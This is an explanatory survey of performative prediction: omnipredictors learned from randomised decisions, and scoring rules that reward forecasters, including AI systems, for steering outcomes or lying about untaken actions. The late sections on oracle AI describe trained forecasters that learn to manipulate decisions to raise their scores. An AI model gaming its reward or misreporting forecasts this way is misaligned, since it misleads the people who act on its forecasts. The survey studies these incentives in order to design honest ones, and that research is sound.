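A user calculates the expected loss of each available decision and picks the one with the lowest. If the goal changes, the user changes the loss function ℓ and repeats the calculation, without retraining the model.

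In this example, the school knows three pupils' exact chances of graduating. The last two columns give the expected squared error of a correct forecast, q(1 − q), where q is the pupil's chance of graduating.

| Pupil | Chance without tutoring | Chance with tutoring | Gain | Error without tutoring | Error with tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
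| Carla | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Suppose the school thinks tutoring a pupil is worthwhile only if it raises the pupil's chance of graduating by more than 0.1. It tutors Ana and Carla but not Ben, which raises the expected number of graduates from 1.5 to 2.2. If the threshold were 0.35, the school would tutor only Carla.

Now suppose the school cares only about predictability. Each decision consists of an action and a published forecast, and the loss is squared error. The school tutors Ana and Ben but not Carla, who would gain most from tutoring, because her outcome is easier to forecast when her chance of graduating is 0.1 than when tutoring raises it to 0.5. The total error is 0.32, compared with 0.50 under the first policy, and the expected number of graduates is 1.82.

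People who disagree about whom to tutor can use the same table. Carla is both the neediest pupil and the one who gains most, so a school with one tutor would choose her on either principle. If tutoring raised her chance of graduating only to 0.12, the two principles would conflict, and choosing Carla over Ana would mean 0.28 fewer expected graduates. Zezulka and Genin criticise methods that output only a list of whom to help, optimised for a single goal. Someone with only a list of the neediest pupils cannot tell how many expected graduates the school would lose by choosing them, and so cannot judge a compromise.

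Nature's function would be enough to answer all these questions, but it may be far too complicated to learn. Kim and Perdomo therefore aim for a weaker guarantee. They fix a collection L of losses and a collection H of decision rules, such as "tutor everyone with grades below a cut-off". A model is a performative omnipredictor with tolerance ε if, for every loss in L, the decisions derived from it have an expected loss at most ε above that of the best rule in H. Each rule's expected loss is calculated on the outcomes that rule would itself produce, so this is performative optimality. A single model achieves it for every loss in L, even if the losses conflict, as when one rewards graduation and another rewards dropping out.

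### From indistinguishable losses to good decisions

A calibrated model can still be useless for choosing between actions. Kim and Perdomo give an example, adapted here to schools. Half the pupils suit one programme and half suit another. Pupils graduate 80% of the time in the programme that suits them and 20% of the time in the other. The school assigns programmes at random, then fits a logistic regression to predict graduation, with one term for the type of pupil and one for the programme. Neither predicts graduation on its own, so the model forecasts a probability of 0.5 for everyone. This forecast is calibrated, because half of all pupils do graduate, but it gives no reason to prefer either programme for any pupil.

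The error shows up as soon as someone asks the model about a particular rule. For the rule "give each pupil the suitable programme", the model expects 50% to graduate, and 80% would. Kim and Perdomo turn this kind of check into two requirements, for every loss in L:

1. For every rule in H, the loss that the model expects is within ε of the true loss.
2. The same holds for the rule read off from the model itself.

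The proof that such a model is an omnipredictor takes three steps. By the second requirement, the read-off rule's true loss is at most ε above its expected loss under the model. That expected loss is no higher than that of any rule in H, because the read-off rule is chosen to minimize expected loss under the model. By the first requirement, the expected loss of any rule in H under the model is at most ε above its true loss. So the read-off rule's true loss is at most 2ε above that of the best rule in H.

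This is a version of the outcome indistinguishability behind performative multicalibration, except that the auditor compares real and simulated outcomes under many different rules, including rules that nobody has used. The first requirement is also useful in practice on its own, because it means that the model estimates what each rule in H would achieve, which both sides in a dispute over allocation need to know.

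To find such a model, Kim and Perdomo's algorithm starts with a probability of 0.5 for every person and decision. Whenever a rule and a loss fail one of the checks, it shifts the probabilities for the decisions that this rule makes. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1 in the two-programme example, the forecasts for suitable programmes go from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and those for unsuitable ones fall to 0.2 in the same way, which takes six corrections in total. In general, if losses lie between 0 and 1, each correction reduces the model's average squared distance from Nature, summed over the decisions, by at least ε². With k decisions that distance can't exceed k, so there are at most k/ε² corrections, or 200 in this example.

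### Why the model can be simpler than the world

Kim and Perdomo's first main theorem follows directly from the bound on corrections. The final model is a stack of at most k/ε² corrections, each built from one loss and one decision rule, so its size depends on how complicated the losses and rules are, the number of decisions and the tolerance, but not on how complicated Nature is.

A correction may use the decision rule derived from the current model, which requires that model's forecasts for all k decisions. The current model may itself contain earlier corrections of this kind, so if each correction called the previous model k times, the model's size could grow as k to the power of the number of corrections. The algorithm avoids this by computing the forecasts for all k decisions in one pass and storing them.

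A model can satisfy the theorem with very little information. Suppose H contains only two rules, "tutor everyone" and "tutor no one". Averaged over Ana, Ben and Carla, the chance of graduating is 0.74 with tutoring and 0.5 without it. A model consisting of these two numbers is a perfect performative omnipredictor for every goal that weighs graduations against the cost of tutoring. At a cost of 0.1, it recommends tutoring all three, which is better than tutoring no one but wastes a tutor on Ben. The model still meets its guarantee, because H contains no rule that tutors Ana and Carla but not Ben. How much "optimal for every goal" means therefore depends on which rules are in H.

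### Learning from random decisions

If the school assigns tutors at random, it can check thousands of rules with one set of records, instead of trying each rule on a separate group of pupils. Suppose 1,000 pupils like Ana, 1,000 like Ben and 1,000 like Carla enter a trial, and a coin flip decides whether each one gets a tutor. For any rule, about half the pupils will happen to get the treatment it prescribes, so the school can use their records to check it.

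| Rule | Pupils whose treatment matched | Expected graduates among them | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor those like Ana and Carla | 1,500 | 400 + 450 + 250 = 1,100 | 73% |
| Tutor those like Ana and Ben | 1,500 | 400 + 460 + 50 = 910 | 61% |

Both rates equal what the rule would achieve if the school adopted it, because chance alone decided which pupils got the treatment the rule would have chosen. Kim and Perdomo use this standard result to bound the number of pupils needed. With two decisions, 1,000 rules, 10 losses and a tolerance of 0.05, their formula gives about 41,000 pupils at 95% confidence. With a million rules, it gives about 63,000. Testing each of the 1,000 rules on its own group of pupils would take roughly 2.6 million pupils.

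When H is too large to check one rule at a time, the algorithm has to search it for a rule that fails. Kim and Perdomo show that this search is an ordinary supervised learning problem called cost-sensitive classification, in which a program sorts cases into classes and some mistakes are penalized more than others. The data are the random-assignment records, which no longer change with the model. This problem is hard in the worst case, but good software for it exists. The reduction is the second main theorem, and it makes no assumption about how strongly or smoothly outcomes respond to decisions, whereas earlier methods for finding performatively optimal models needed strong assumptions about this.

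The bound on the full sample is much larger. The rules derived from the model change with every correction, and in Kim and Perdomo's analysis each round of checking them uses new records. With the same numbers, there could be 800 rounds of about 41,000 pupils each, for a total of more than 30 million. This is a worst case, and Kim and Perdomo did not try to find the best possible bounds. Still, the theorem shows only that the number of pupils needed grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets harder, and a real school district may not have enough of them.

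### Moving to a new population

A model trained in one district may be used in another with a different mix of pupils. Suppose a third of the pupils in the first district resemble Carla, and half do in the second. An average over the second district equals an average over the first in which pupils like Carla count 1.5 times and the others 0.75 times. Kim and Perdomo multiply each loss by such weights during training and require the model to pass the checks for the weighted losses as well. The model is then an omnipredictor for every population the chosen weights describe.

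Someone who uses the model in the second district doesn't need to know the weights. The best decision for Carla depends on her own chances, and counting her 1.5 times in the average doesn't change which decision is best for her.

The bound on the model's size is multiplied by the square of the largest weight, so a weight of 1.5 raises the bound by a factor of 2.25. If pupils like Carla made up one in a thousand pupils in the first district and half in the second, the weight would be 500 and the factor 250,000. The guarantee also requires that the same pupil respond to tutoring in the same way in both districts, so it doesn't cover a district with worse tutors.

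### Why this gives optimality and multicalibration gives stability

Both methods compare real outcomes with simulated ones, but they learn from different data. K29, the algorithm behind performative multicalibration, uses only the outcomes that followed its own forecasts. Optimality, which *From Fairness to Infinity* calls "inherently a counterfactual statement", also depends on what other forecasts would have caused. Random assignment provides data on those effects.

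In the loan example, suppose the bank can publish any of the 11 forecasts 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. It first assigns them at random to learn a model of the default rate that follows each one. Whether the bank wants low squared error or few defaults, it will then choose a forecast of 0, which isn't calibrated. K29 would have led it towards the calibrated forecast of 0.4. A bank that wants a calibrated forecast can look for a p at which the model's default rate equals p, but the omniprediction guarantee doesn't cover that search. The guarantee applies to average losses, which can be good even when the model is wrong about the default rate after a particular forecast.

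In ordinary prediction, where decisions don't affect outcomes, multicalibration is enough to produce an omnipredictor. Kim and Perdomo explain why the same approach requires many more calibration checks when decisions do affect outcomes. The best decision for a person depends on the full list of that person's forecasts, one for each possible decision, so full calibration has to hold among people who share the same list. If the model rounds its forecasts to 10 values, there are 10 groups to check with one forecast per person and 100,000 with five.

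They propose two less demanding conditions. The first compares average forecasts with average outcomes among the people to whom a given rule assigns a given decision. The second, decision calibration, groups people by the decision that the model recommends and ignores the rest of its list of forecasts. Together, the conditions give an omnipredictor for every bounded loss that depends only on the decision and the outcome. However, searching for a violation of the second condition may take time that grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

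### Where the assumptions bind

Random assignment is the hardest requirement to meet. No hospital could justify withdrawing life support from coma patients by lottery, for example. In a tutoring trial with even odds and 1,000 pupils like Carla, 500 would go without tutoring, and about 200 fewer would graduate than if all had received it. The odds can be uneven, as long as they are known and every possible decision has some chance of being chosen. Tutoring nine in ten of these pupils would cut the loss to about 40 graduates, but each untutored pupil would then have to count ten times in the estimates, which would make them much noisier. A school with too few tutors can defend a lottery more easily, since it has to turn some pupils away anyway.

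Kim and Perdomo leave open the problem of learning from ordinary records. Zezulka and Genin are more optimistic and point to recent statistical methods that estimate each person's outcome with and without a treatment. These methods assume that the records contain everything that affected both the decision and the outcome. That assumption fails in the example of the keen parents if the school never recorded how keen they were.

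An institution might first want to know whether its decisions affect outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes testing for this effect, called outcome performativity, by intervention. It also describes narrower models, in which only a wrong prediction changes the outcome. Those models require someone to choose the desirable outcome beforehand, whereas users of a performative omnipredictor can choose it later.

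The number of decisions, k, must be finite, and the bound on the number of records grows with the cube of k. Going from two decisions to the bank's 11 forecasts therefore multiplies the bound by more than 160. Outcome performativity also assumes that people don't change their features to get a better decision. Kim and Perdomo say it is "not at all obvious" what stable part of Nature one should model when predictions affect both features and outcomes.

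Each loss concerns one person at a time, so it doesn't account for a limited budget. With a cost of 0.1, the model recommends tutoring both Ana and Carla, even if there is only one tutor. The school can raise the cost until the number of recommendations fits the budget, and at 0.35 the model recommends tutoring only Carla. *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (2025) treats limits more directly, extending earlier work on omniprediction with constraints to forecasts made in sequence for many decision-makers. Neither approach deals with spillovers. If Ana and Carla share a tutor and each learns less, Ana's chance of graduating depends on the decision about Carla, so there is no longer a function p*(x, d) to learn.

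The framework also assumes that Nature stays fixed while people use the model, which is doubtful when the "decision" is a number published to influence someone. Zezulka and Genin imagine caseworkers in Graz who reserve training for jobseekers at moderate risk. The modellers want more women to get training, so they label more women as moderate-risk. This works until the caseworkers notice the scores have shifted, suspect the modellers are understating the risks, and start reserving places for the low-risk group, which contains more men. The modellers' steering has changed how the caseworkers respond to the scores. Showing the caseworkers each jobseeker's prospects with and without training would give them less reason for suspicion, because those numbers don't depend on what the modellers want.

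### Progress since 2025

Much of the recent progress has been in ordinary omniprediction. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, prove that multicalibration is strictly harder than omniprediction, so methods that go through multicalibration need more data than necessary. They give a direct algorithm whose predictor doesn't randomise. Kim and Perdomo's algorithm also skips full multicalibration, but the reduction in data may not carry over to it, because it has to learn about every possible decision, not only the one people took.

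Other algorithms make forecasts one at a time and aim for low regret under many losses at once. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) reports that recent algorithms achieve this for any finite collection of bounded losses. Their total regret after T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. But when forecasts influence outcomes, low regret gives only a form of stability, as *From Fairness to Infinity* explains for its own algorithms.

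In 2024, that paper named online performative omniprediction as a direction for future research. Such a method would learn while making decisions, without a separate trial. For many goals at once, it would compete with the outcomes that every other rule would have caused. It would still have to experiment sometimes. A school that never tutors pupils like Carla will not find out that tutoring would raise their chance of graduating from 0.1 to 0.5, no matter how long it keeps records.

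## Whether scoring rules reward honest forecasts

The methods described so far assume that the forecaster will follow them. A paid expert or a trained AI system may instead publish whatever forecast brings the highest reward. The usual way to reward honest forecasts is with a proper scoring rule, which on average gives the highest score for reporting the true probability, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. If it does, the forecaster can also raise its score by making the outcome easier to predict.

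### Why predictable outcomes pay

Take the Brier score as the reward, written as minus the squared error so that higher is better. A forecaster who publishes p has an expected score of

−(p − g(p))² − g(p)(1 − g(p)).

The first term penalizes the gap between the forecast and the true probability, and the second penalizes uncertainty about the outcome. A forecast that influences the outcome changes both terms.

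Suppose an economist forecasts the probability that inflation will exceed its target. The probability is 0.7 if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a forecast p moves it a fifth of the way towards p, to g(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p. The only correct forecast is 0.7, where g(p) = p.

| Forecast | True probability | Penalty for the gap | Penalty for uncertainty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
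| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.2100 | −0.2100 |
| 0.77 | 0.714 | 0.0031 | 0.2042 | −0.2073 |
| 0.90 | 0.740 | 0.0256 | 0.1924 | −0.2180 |

The economist earns most by exaggerating slightly. Raising the forecast from 0.70 to 0.71 opens a gap of 0.008 between the forecast and the true probability, which adds a penalty of 0.008² = 0.000064. It also moves the true probability from 0.700 to 0.702, which reduces the penalty for uncertainty by about 0.0008, more than ten times as much. The added penalty grows with the square of the lie and the reduction grows roughly in proportion to it. Some small lie therefore improves the expected score unless the fixed point is exactly 0.5, where the penalty for uncertainty is level, or the slope of g at the fixed point is zero.

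Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if the response function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the forecast with the highest expected score has zero probability of being a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. The result holds for every sufficiently smooth, strictly proper scoring rule and any number of outcomes.

Whether forecasters overstate or understate a probability depends on how people respond to the forecast. Chan finds that when the outcome drifts towards the forecast, as in the inflation example, forecasters overstate probabilities above 0.5 and understate those below it. When confident forecasts make the outcome less certain, forecasters do the reverse. In the earlier example of the candidate whose supporters stay at home if victory looks assured, the correct public forecast was about 0.73. A forecaster paid by the Brier score does best by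 announcing 0.68, which makes the candidate's chance 0.76, because the lower forecast keeps supporters motivated and so makes the result more predictable.

Chan counts a forecast as honest if it matches the probability that would hold if nobody published a forecast, which is 0.8 for this candidate. By that standard, even 0.73, the forecast that is correct once published, is a misreport. This fixed point seems a better standard for a public forecast, since readers take the number at face value.

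### Why no proper rule is neutral

A different proper scoring rule cannot remove the incentive entirely. For any one forecast, the expected payment is a weighted average of the payment if the event happens and the payment if it doesn't, so its graph against the true probability is a straight line. Under a proper rule, honesty earns the highest expected payment at every true probability p. An honest forecaster's expected pay, G(p), therefore follows the upper edge of these lines, which bends upwards. If the rule is strictly proper, G bends upwards everywhere, so it cannot be level, and an honest forecaster must expect more pay at some true probabilities than at others.

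The curve also determines the size of the lie. At a best-paid forecast strictly between 0 and 1,

p − g(p) = (slope of g) × (slope of G) / (curvature of G).

The slope of g measures the forecaster's influence, and the slope of G measures how much a small increase in the outcome's probability would raise the expected score. The curvature of G measures how heavily the rule penalizes a gap between the forecast and the true probability. For the Brier score, the right-hand side is the slope of g times (p − 0.5). In the inflation example, this is 0.2 × 0.267 = 0.053, which is the gap between the exact optimal forecast of 0.767 and the true probability of 0.713.

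With the Brier score, the error is therefore at most half the steepest slope of g. Oesterheld and colleagues found forecasts that reach this limit for slopes up to 0.5. With a slope of only 0.1, a forecaster can get its best score by calling an event certain when its probability is 0.95. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, has a smaller maximum error of about 0.22 times the steepest slope. It also gives an infinite penalty for certainty that turns out to be wrong, which matters when readers care about the difference between a risk of zero and a risk of 5%.

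To see how large the errors might be with more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear response functions for forecasts of five outcomes, scored by the Brier rule. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, leaving 948. They measured errors by Euclidean distance, so moving 0.07 of probability from one outcome to another is a distance of about 0.10.

| Distance from the best-paid forecast | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
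|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the true probabilities it produced | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| To the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

The errors were larger when the forecast had more influence (a correlation of 0.31) and when the fixed point was further from equal probabilities for all five outcomes (0.41). These figures show what can happen when influence is strong. The average influence in the simulation was about as strong as in the loan example, and many real forecasts probably have much less.

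### The price of a more honest rule

By the formula for the error, the forecast with the highest expected score must be nearly correct if the curvature of G is large compared with its slope everywhere. The exponential function G(p) = e^(Kp) has this property when K is large. Its slope divided by its curvature is 1/K at every p, so the error is at most the steepest slope of g divided by K. If the slope of g is never more than 0.5, setting K to 50 keeps the error to at most 0.01.

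But the stakes then become very uneven. The penalty for a given misreport is proportional to e^(Kq), where q is the true probability. With K = 50, the penalty for the same misreport is e^25, or about 72 billion, times larger at a probability of 0.75 than at 0.25. If the expert would lose one cent at 0.25, they would lose about $720 million at 0.75. Training a machine-learning model with such a rule would provide almost no incentive for accuracy at low probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with a similar guarantee has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

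With three or more outcomes, uneven stakes are not enough to ensure honesty. The possible forecasts for three outcomes form a triangle, and the expected score for an honest forecast can be plotted as a surface above it. Honest forecasts on the same contour line of this surface have the same expected score. A lie that moves the forecast a short way along a contour lowers the expected score very little. The proof constructs a response function in which such a lie also moves the true probabilities uphill, where expected scores are higher. Making the surface steeper doesn't help, because it also increases the gain from moving uphill.

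The theorem shows that some error is unavoidable, but the lower bound it proves is small. When influence is weak, the worst-case error is at least about 0.013 times the strength of the influence, or 0.0013 for a strength of 0.1. The true minimum may be larger. An institution that can tolerate errors of a percentage point might still find an adequate rule for three outcomes.

### Which correct forecast pays best

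When several forecasts are correct, a scoring rule also gives the forecaster a reason to prefer some of them to others. In the earlier bank run example, the newspaper's forecast is correct at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The next table gives the newspaper's expected Brier scores for these forecasts and for two false ones.

| Published chance of a run | True chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.078 |
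| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | −0.054 |

Among the correct forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9 earn the same pay, although a run is unlikely at 0.1 and likely at 0.9. The forecast of 0.6 can never earn the most, because the pay curve bends upwards, so a point between two others cannot be the highest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the same for any strictly proper rule and any number of outcomes. If the newspaper may also publish false forecasts, it does best by announcing that a run is certain, and about 95% of the banks it says this about will then suffer one.

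An exponential rule with a large K would make the newspaper nearly honest, but would favour the highest fixed point, which is panic. Reversing the curve, so that low probabilities score highest, would favour 0.1 instead. Oesterheld and colleagues consider any such preference a possible danger, because the forecaster still has a motive other than accuracy. The preference could be useful here, because everyone agrees that a calm bank is better. But whoever writes the scoring rule would then be choosing the outcome, which is harder to justify for an election forecast.

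### Lies about the action nobody takes

Forecasting the outcome of each possible action separately can avoid the search for a fixed point. But paying for the accuracy of these conditional forecasts creates another problem, which Othman and Sandholm described in 2010. Boeken and colleagues restate the 2010 example with the Brier score. A decision-maker can take action A, which succeeds with probability 0.5, or action B, which succeeds with probability 0.25, and always takes the action with the higher forecast probability of success.

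| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | Chance of success | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | B | 0.25 | −0.19 |

The expert scores higher by understating the better action's chance of success, because B, which usually fails, is easier to predict than A, which succeeds half the time. Comparing forecasts with outcomes can't expose the lie, because the decision-maker never tries A, and B succeeds a quarter of the time, as forecast. Lying also scores higher under the log score, which Othman and Sandholm used (−0.56, against −0.69 for honesty).

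Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can fix this for a single expert if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. Boeken and colleagues add that ordinary scoring rules can fail even more badly when people respond to the forecasts in other ways. For example, if an official chooses the harder-to-predict action whenever the forecasts are close to the truth, the expert may gain by misstating the forecast for the action the official ends up taking.

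An expert can have a motive to lie even when the outcomes of two actions are equally easy to predict. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, consider a manager who must hire one of two developers and runs a prediction market on each. The markets pay traders for improving on the previous forecast, and the manager cancels the market on the developer who isn't hired. The current forecasts give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader who knows that the true chances are 70% for A and 80% for B can improve only A's forecast, and gets paid for this only if the manager hires A. The trader therefore raises A's forecast to 70% and pushes B's below that. The manager then hires A, whose chance of finishing on time is ten percentage points lower than B's.

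### Choosing actions at random

Both lies work only because the rejected action is never tested. Chen and colleagues fix this by having the decision-maker choose at random, giving every action some chance, and divide the expert's score by the probability of the action taken. If the decision-maker takes action a with probability d, that action contributes d × (expected score for a)/d to the expert's expected reward, which equals the expected score for a. The probabilities cancel, so the expert gains nothing by changing them.

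In the example from 2010, an honest expert now expects a score of −0.25 − 0.1875 = −0.4375, whatever probabilities the decision-maker uses to choose an action. Claiming that A succeeds with probability 0.2 lowers the expected score by (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09. If the decision-maker chose randomly but left out the division, the expert would still gain by making the more predictable action more likely to be chosen.

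Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is strictly the best policy in a market only if the decision-maker gives every action a nonzero probability. If the better action succeeds with probability 0.5 and the worse with probability 0.25, taking the worse action 5% of the time lowers the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4875, which may be acceptable. But no hospital would withhold an effective treatment from one patient in twenty to keep its forecaster honest. Making bad actions rarer increases the largest possible payment without limit, because the decision-maker multiplies the score for the rare action by 20 when its probability is 5%, and by 1,000 when it is 0.1%.

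*Joint Scoring Rules* also objects that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that an AI system in training would need enormous amounts of data to learn from actions that almost never happen. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) tested the method on simulated agents that each held part of the information needed for a decision. The agents learned to report accurately when the choice was random and to manipulate the choice when it was not, although the decisions were often still good.

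### Paying for results or for accuracy alone

Another approach is to pay the expert whatever the outcome is worth to the decision-maker. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the expert expects 0.5 from steering the decision-maker to A and 0.25 from steering them to B. The expert now wants the decision-maker to take the best action. But the forecasts may still be badly wrong, because reporting 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B leads to the same action and the same expected pay as reporting the true probabilities.

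Boeken and colleagues correct this by adding a small accuracy bonus. If the decision-maker knows that the two actions differ in value by more than 0.2, the bonus can be 0.2 times (1 − squared error). An honest forecast then has an expected score of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65, compared with 0.618 for exaggerating A's chance to 0.9 and about 0.41 for steering the decision-maker to B. The bonus is too small to make the wrong action worthwhile. It makes an accurate forecast for A strictly better than an inaccurate one, but the forecast for B can still be wrong.

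This requires the decision-maker to know roughly how far apart the actions are before asking the expert. The decision-maker must also assign a numerical value to every outcome, which is easy for a construction deadline but hard for a government's policy on AI. *Joint Scoring Rules* notes that some outcomes might change what the decision-maker values or whether they report those values truthfully.

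Instead of changing what the expert cares about, an institution can remove the penalty for uncertainty and pay only for a small gap between forecast and truth. It doesn't know the true probability, but it can estimate the squared gap without bias from repeated outcomes. Suppose an event happens in a fraction r of n cases that all received the forecast p. Boeken and colleagues use

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

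The correction is needed because r varies by chance, which on average adds q(1 − q)/n to (r − p)², where q is the true probability. The expected value of r(1 − r)/(n − 1) is exactly q(1 − q)/n, so subtracting r(1 − r)/(n − 1) leaves the squared gap, (q − p)², on average.

In the loan example, scoring by squared error rewarded a false forecast of 0. Suppose 20 of 100 borrowers default after that forecast. The estimated squared gap between the forecast and the default rate is 0.04 − 0.16/99 = 0.038. If the bank instead forecasts 0.4 and 40 of 100 default, the estimate is −0.24/99 = −0.002, which is below zero because of the correction for sampling noise. A bank that wants a low estimate will now forecast honestly. The method works however the forecast affects the outcome, provided a correct forecast exists. In principle, two cases for each action are enough, though the estimates would then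 be very noisy.

Its main drawback is that it needs repeated cases under the same forecast, which rules out presidential elections. It also gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one fixed point to another, so the newspaper would get the same reward for forecasting calm as for forecasting panic. And it only partly solves the problem of the rejected action. An expert who forecasts 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B has no measured error, because the decision-maker takes B and the forecast for B is right. The expert no longer has a motive to lie about A, but still has none to tell the truth about it.

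Chan proposes a similar separation for human experts, paying them a fixed salary and penalizing them if an audit finds a misreport. The salary removes the reward for predictable outcomes. Adding audits to an ordinary scoring rule is less effective. In the inflation example, an expected penalty equal to the square of the misreport reduces the best-paid forecast from 0.767 to 0.725, and larger penalties bring it closer to 0.7 without reaching it. An auditor would need good evidence of what the expert believed, such as internal documents. Chan does not know how to impose a comparable penalty on an algorithm.

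### Competition between forecasters

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson, who also worked on the 2023 paper with Oesterheld, proposes asking two forecasters and paying each one their own score minus the other's. Suppose they forecast p₁ and p₂ for the action taken, and its true probability of success is q. With the Brier score, the first forecaster's expected pay is

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

Both forecasters face the same penalty for uncertainty, so it cancels out. A forecaster no longer gains an advantage by steering the decision-maker towards a predictable action, because its rival benefits equally.

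The decision-maker must also combine the forecasts in a suitable way, for example by believing the more favourable forecast for each action. In the 2010 example, suppose both forecasters understate A's chance as 0.2. The decision-maker takes B and both forecasters earn zero. Either forecaster can gain by telling the truth about A, since the decision-maker will then take A and the honest forecaster will win 0.09 from the other. Suppose instead that one forecaster overstates B's chance as 0.9. The decision-maker takes B, and a rival who honestly forecast 0.25 wins 0.42. In any equilibrium, both forecasters tell the truth about the best action and the decision-maker takes it.

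Hudson also proves that only zero-sum rules can achieve this, among rules that treat actions, outcomes and forecasters symmetrically. To get honest forecasts for several actions, the decision-maker can choose at random among only those they would be willing to take, so they need not risk terrible ones. They can find the best of 1,000 actions in about ten comparisons by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining list with the other.

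The list needs to be detailed. Hudson imagines a professor who asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants but not their dishes. A forecast that lunch at one of them will be disappointing may lead the professor to order something cheap there, so the forecast again affects the meal.

The theory also assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, which is a more serious limitation. If one forecaster knows more about A and both know the same about B, the better-informed one can win money only when the decision-maker takes A. That forecaster has the same motive as the trader who talked down developer B. The theory does not yet cover this case.

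Hudson's experiments are somewhat reassuring about zero-sum competition. In a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation, a neural network forecast the outcome of each action, and a decision-maker favoured the actions that looked best. Hudson deliberately trained the network to account for its effect on the decision. Without competition, the network became very accurate about the actions taken, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and results kept improving.

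In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same network eliminated the manipulation faster and more completely than removing the incentive for it did. The forecasts differed because the software randomly switched off parts of the network, so this was a mild test of unequal information and does not show what would happen between competing forecasters with separate sources of information.

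### AI systems confined to prediction

Oracle AI motivates much of this work. It is a proposal to make very capable AI systems safer by having them only answer questions or make forecasts, rather than pursue goals in the world. A system rewarded for accuracy may still have a reason to influence the world if people act on its forecasts. Hudson gives an extreme version of the concern, that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one".

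Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed counterfactual oracles, which forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast. To train one, its operators occasionally hide a forecast at random and reward the system only for its accuracy on those occasions. Since a hidden forecast cannot affect anything, ordinary scoring rules again reward honest forecasts. But the system then reports the probability of the outcome if nobody reads the forecast. In the loan example that is 0.2, which is wrong once the bank acts on it. The method suits questions about what will happen if nobody intervenes, and it needs enough hidden forecasts to learn from.

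A system trained for accuracy does not necessarily learn to steer. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that it depends on whether training treats the outcome as given. Suppose a model publishes p, observes whether the event happens, and adjusts p to improve its score on that outcome. With the Brier score, the average adjustment is proportional to

2(g(p) − p),

which is zero at a fixed point. The full slope of the expected score has an extra term, (2p − 1) times the slope of g, for the effect of the forecast on the outcome. In the inflation example at p = 0.7, the first expression is zero and the extra term is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Ordinary training leaves this term out, so it doesn't push the model towards exaggeration.

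Under suitable conditions, such training leads to a fixed point, though which one depends on where it starts, as with the newspaper's daily updates. Oesterheld and colleagues reach similar conclusions about no-regret learning, when regret is measured against other forecasts scored on the same outcomes, and about prediction markets in which each trader has little effect on the price. In these cases, nobody picks the fixed point for its predictability or its benefits.

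Other kinds of training include the extra term. Reinforcement learning can do so if the system tries different forecasts and learns to repeat the ones that score highest, because the scores reflect the outcomes the forecasts caused. Selection among models has the same effect. Suppose a company tests two models on many similar banks and keeps the one with the better Brier score. If one always forecasts 0.9 and the other always forecasts 1, the company will probably keep the second, however it trained them.

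Hudson lists other ways steering could arise. A model might learn to search through possible forecasts and compare their expected scores. A model trained only on historical data, where its forecasts had no influence, might behave differently once it can recognise that people are reading them. Economic competition could also favour forecasters whose predictions come true because they influenced the outcome. These mechanisms are plausible, but Hudson's experiments are not evidence that they operate in practice, because the training included an incentive to steer. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that the right incentives in training do not guarantee how a model will behave afterwards.

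### Believing what your belief makes true

Philosophers face a version of the same problem when they treat accuracy as the goal of belief. A degree of belief is like a forecast a person makes to themselves, and a scoring rule can measure how accurate it is. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves asked what someone who aims for accuracy should believe when the belief affects the facts.

In Hilary Greaves's best-known case, Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the ten will come out with probability 0.5. If she is certain that no child is there, all ten will come out.

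| Belief that the child is there | Belief that each of the ten will come out | Expected total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Emily has more accurate beliefs overall if she denies what she can plainly see. Philosophers call this an epistemic bribe, in which accepting one false belief leads to several accurate ones. The economist's exaggeration has the same structure, since a small error makes the outcome easier to predict.

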